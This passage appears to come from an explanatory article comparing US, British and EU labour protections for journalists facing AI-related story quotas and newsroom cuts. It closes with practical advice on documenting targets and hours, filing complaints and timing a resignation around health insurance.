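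EEOC guidance limits what an employer can do in two ways. In one example, a salesperson takes five months of leave as an accommodation and then loses her job because her sales for the whole year are too low. The commission treats that dismissal as unlawful. An employer must also apply its production standard to everyone in practice. If half the newsroom misses the target of eight stories without consequences, the employer will struggle to justify dismissing the one person with lupus for missing it.

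Contracts can add paid time off, which neither federal law provides. *The Modesto Bee* gives full-time staff ten paid sick days a year. Those who have a doctor's certificate and qualify for disability pay can also get 60% of base pay for up to 26 weeks. But McClatchy can change the newspaper's health plan without bargaining, as long as it makes the same change for non-union staff.

### How do Britain and the European Union compare?

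The European Union and Britain both limit working hours more strictly than the United States. EU law caps the average working week at 48 hours, including overtime, and Britain kept that limit after it left. The invented team of five writers, at 50 hours each, would exceed it. With 10 fixed hours and 4 hours per piece, a writer can finish nine and a half pieces in 48 hours, so the employer would have to lower the quota slightly, speed up the work or hire someone.

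The cap has large gaps. In Britain a worker can agree in writing to opt out, and some EU countries allow this too. British workers can refuse to sign, or cancel later with notice, but someone afraid of redundancy may not feel free to do either. Employers in Britain normally average hours over 17 weeks, or over 26 for work that needs continuity, which can include the press. British workers also have a right to a 20-minute break in any shift of more than six hours. The Reach journalist who had no proper lunch on an eight-hour shift would normally have been entitled to that break, although press employers can sometimes give the rest later instead.

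The EU's top court ruled in 2019 that employers must have a reliable system to measure each worker's daily hours. For writers who check AI copy in the evening, this requirement may be as useful as the cap on working hours. None of these rules limits how much work someone has to do in an hour.

EU law requires larger employers to inform and consult employee representatives about decisions likely to substantially change how work is organised, which could include introducing an AI system for drafting articles. German works councils, which staff elect, have stronger rights and can bring in an outside expert on AI at the employer's expense. However, German law restricts some works council rights at media companies. In Britain, employers with 50 or more staff have a comparable duty only if enough employees ask for it. Consultation doesn't always end in agreement. The Reuters Institute reports that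 Italy's main journalists' union called two days of strikes because publishers refused basic rules on AI.

British and American law differ most clearly on redundancies. A British employer that plans to dismiss 20 or more people at one establishment within 90 days must consult their representatives about ways to avoid or reduce the cuts. Consultation must start at least 30 days before the first dismissal, or 45 days if the employer plans to dismiss 100 or more. The closest American federal law requires 60 days' notice of a mass layoff but no discussion of alternatives, and it generally applies only when at least 50 people at one site lose their jobs. McClatchy spread more than 90 cuts over 17 publications, so most and perhaps all of its newsrooms lost fewer than 50 people.

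British employees can also challenge an unfair dismissal, including one for missing an unreasonable target. They currently need two years' service to do so, but will need only six months' from January 2027. An American reporter without a union contract usually has no equivalent right.

### What can a worker who has to stay do?

The first step is to get the target in writing. If an editor announces a quota in a meeting, the writer can send a short email afterwards: "I understand you'd like eight stories a shift, including AI rewrites. Does that include checking quotes, and what should I drop if I can't do both?" The editor may lower the target in response. If not, the writer has evidence of what the employer asked for, which she could use in a grievance, a disability claim or an application for unemployment benefits.

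She should then keep a daily record of when she starts and stops, how many pieces she finishes, and how long she spends checking each one. It also helps to note the errors she catches. If an American employer has kept poor records, courts can accept a worker's reasonable estimate of unpaid hours, and notes made at the time are much more convincing than memory. She should keep confidential material out of the log and avoid forwarding company documents to a private account.

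The same log can help establish whether she is exempt from overtime. She can find out how her employer classifies her from her payslip or the personnel department, but her job title doesn't determine whether she is exempt. If her salary is below the state minimum, or she spends most of her time on routine rewrites, a state labour office or an employment lawyer can check her status. Claims under federal law normally cover the past two years, or three if the employer broke the law wilfully.

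A complaint about the quota is usually safer and more persuasive when several people make it together. Union members should tell their representative straight away, since at a paper like *The Modesto Bee* the union has 35 days to act. If illness makes the quota hard to meet, a writer should ask for leave or an accommodation before she misses a target, because the EEOC says employers don't have to withdraw a poor rating or a warning given before the request. She doesn't have to tell her colleagues the diagnosis, though the employer can ask for medical evidence when the need isn't obvious.

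Before resigning, a writer should ask for the exact date her insurance ends and put the 30-day and 60-day deadlines for replacing it in her calendar. If the plan runs to the end of the month in which she leaves, moving her last day from Friday 30 October to Monday 2 November would give her four more weeks of insurance for one more day of work.
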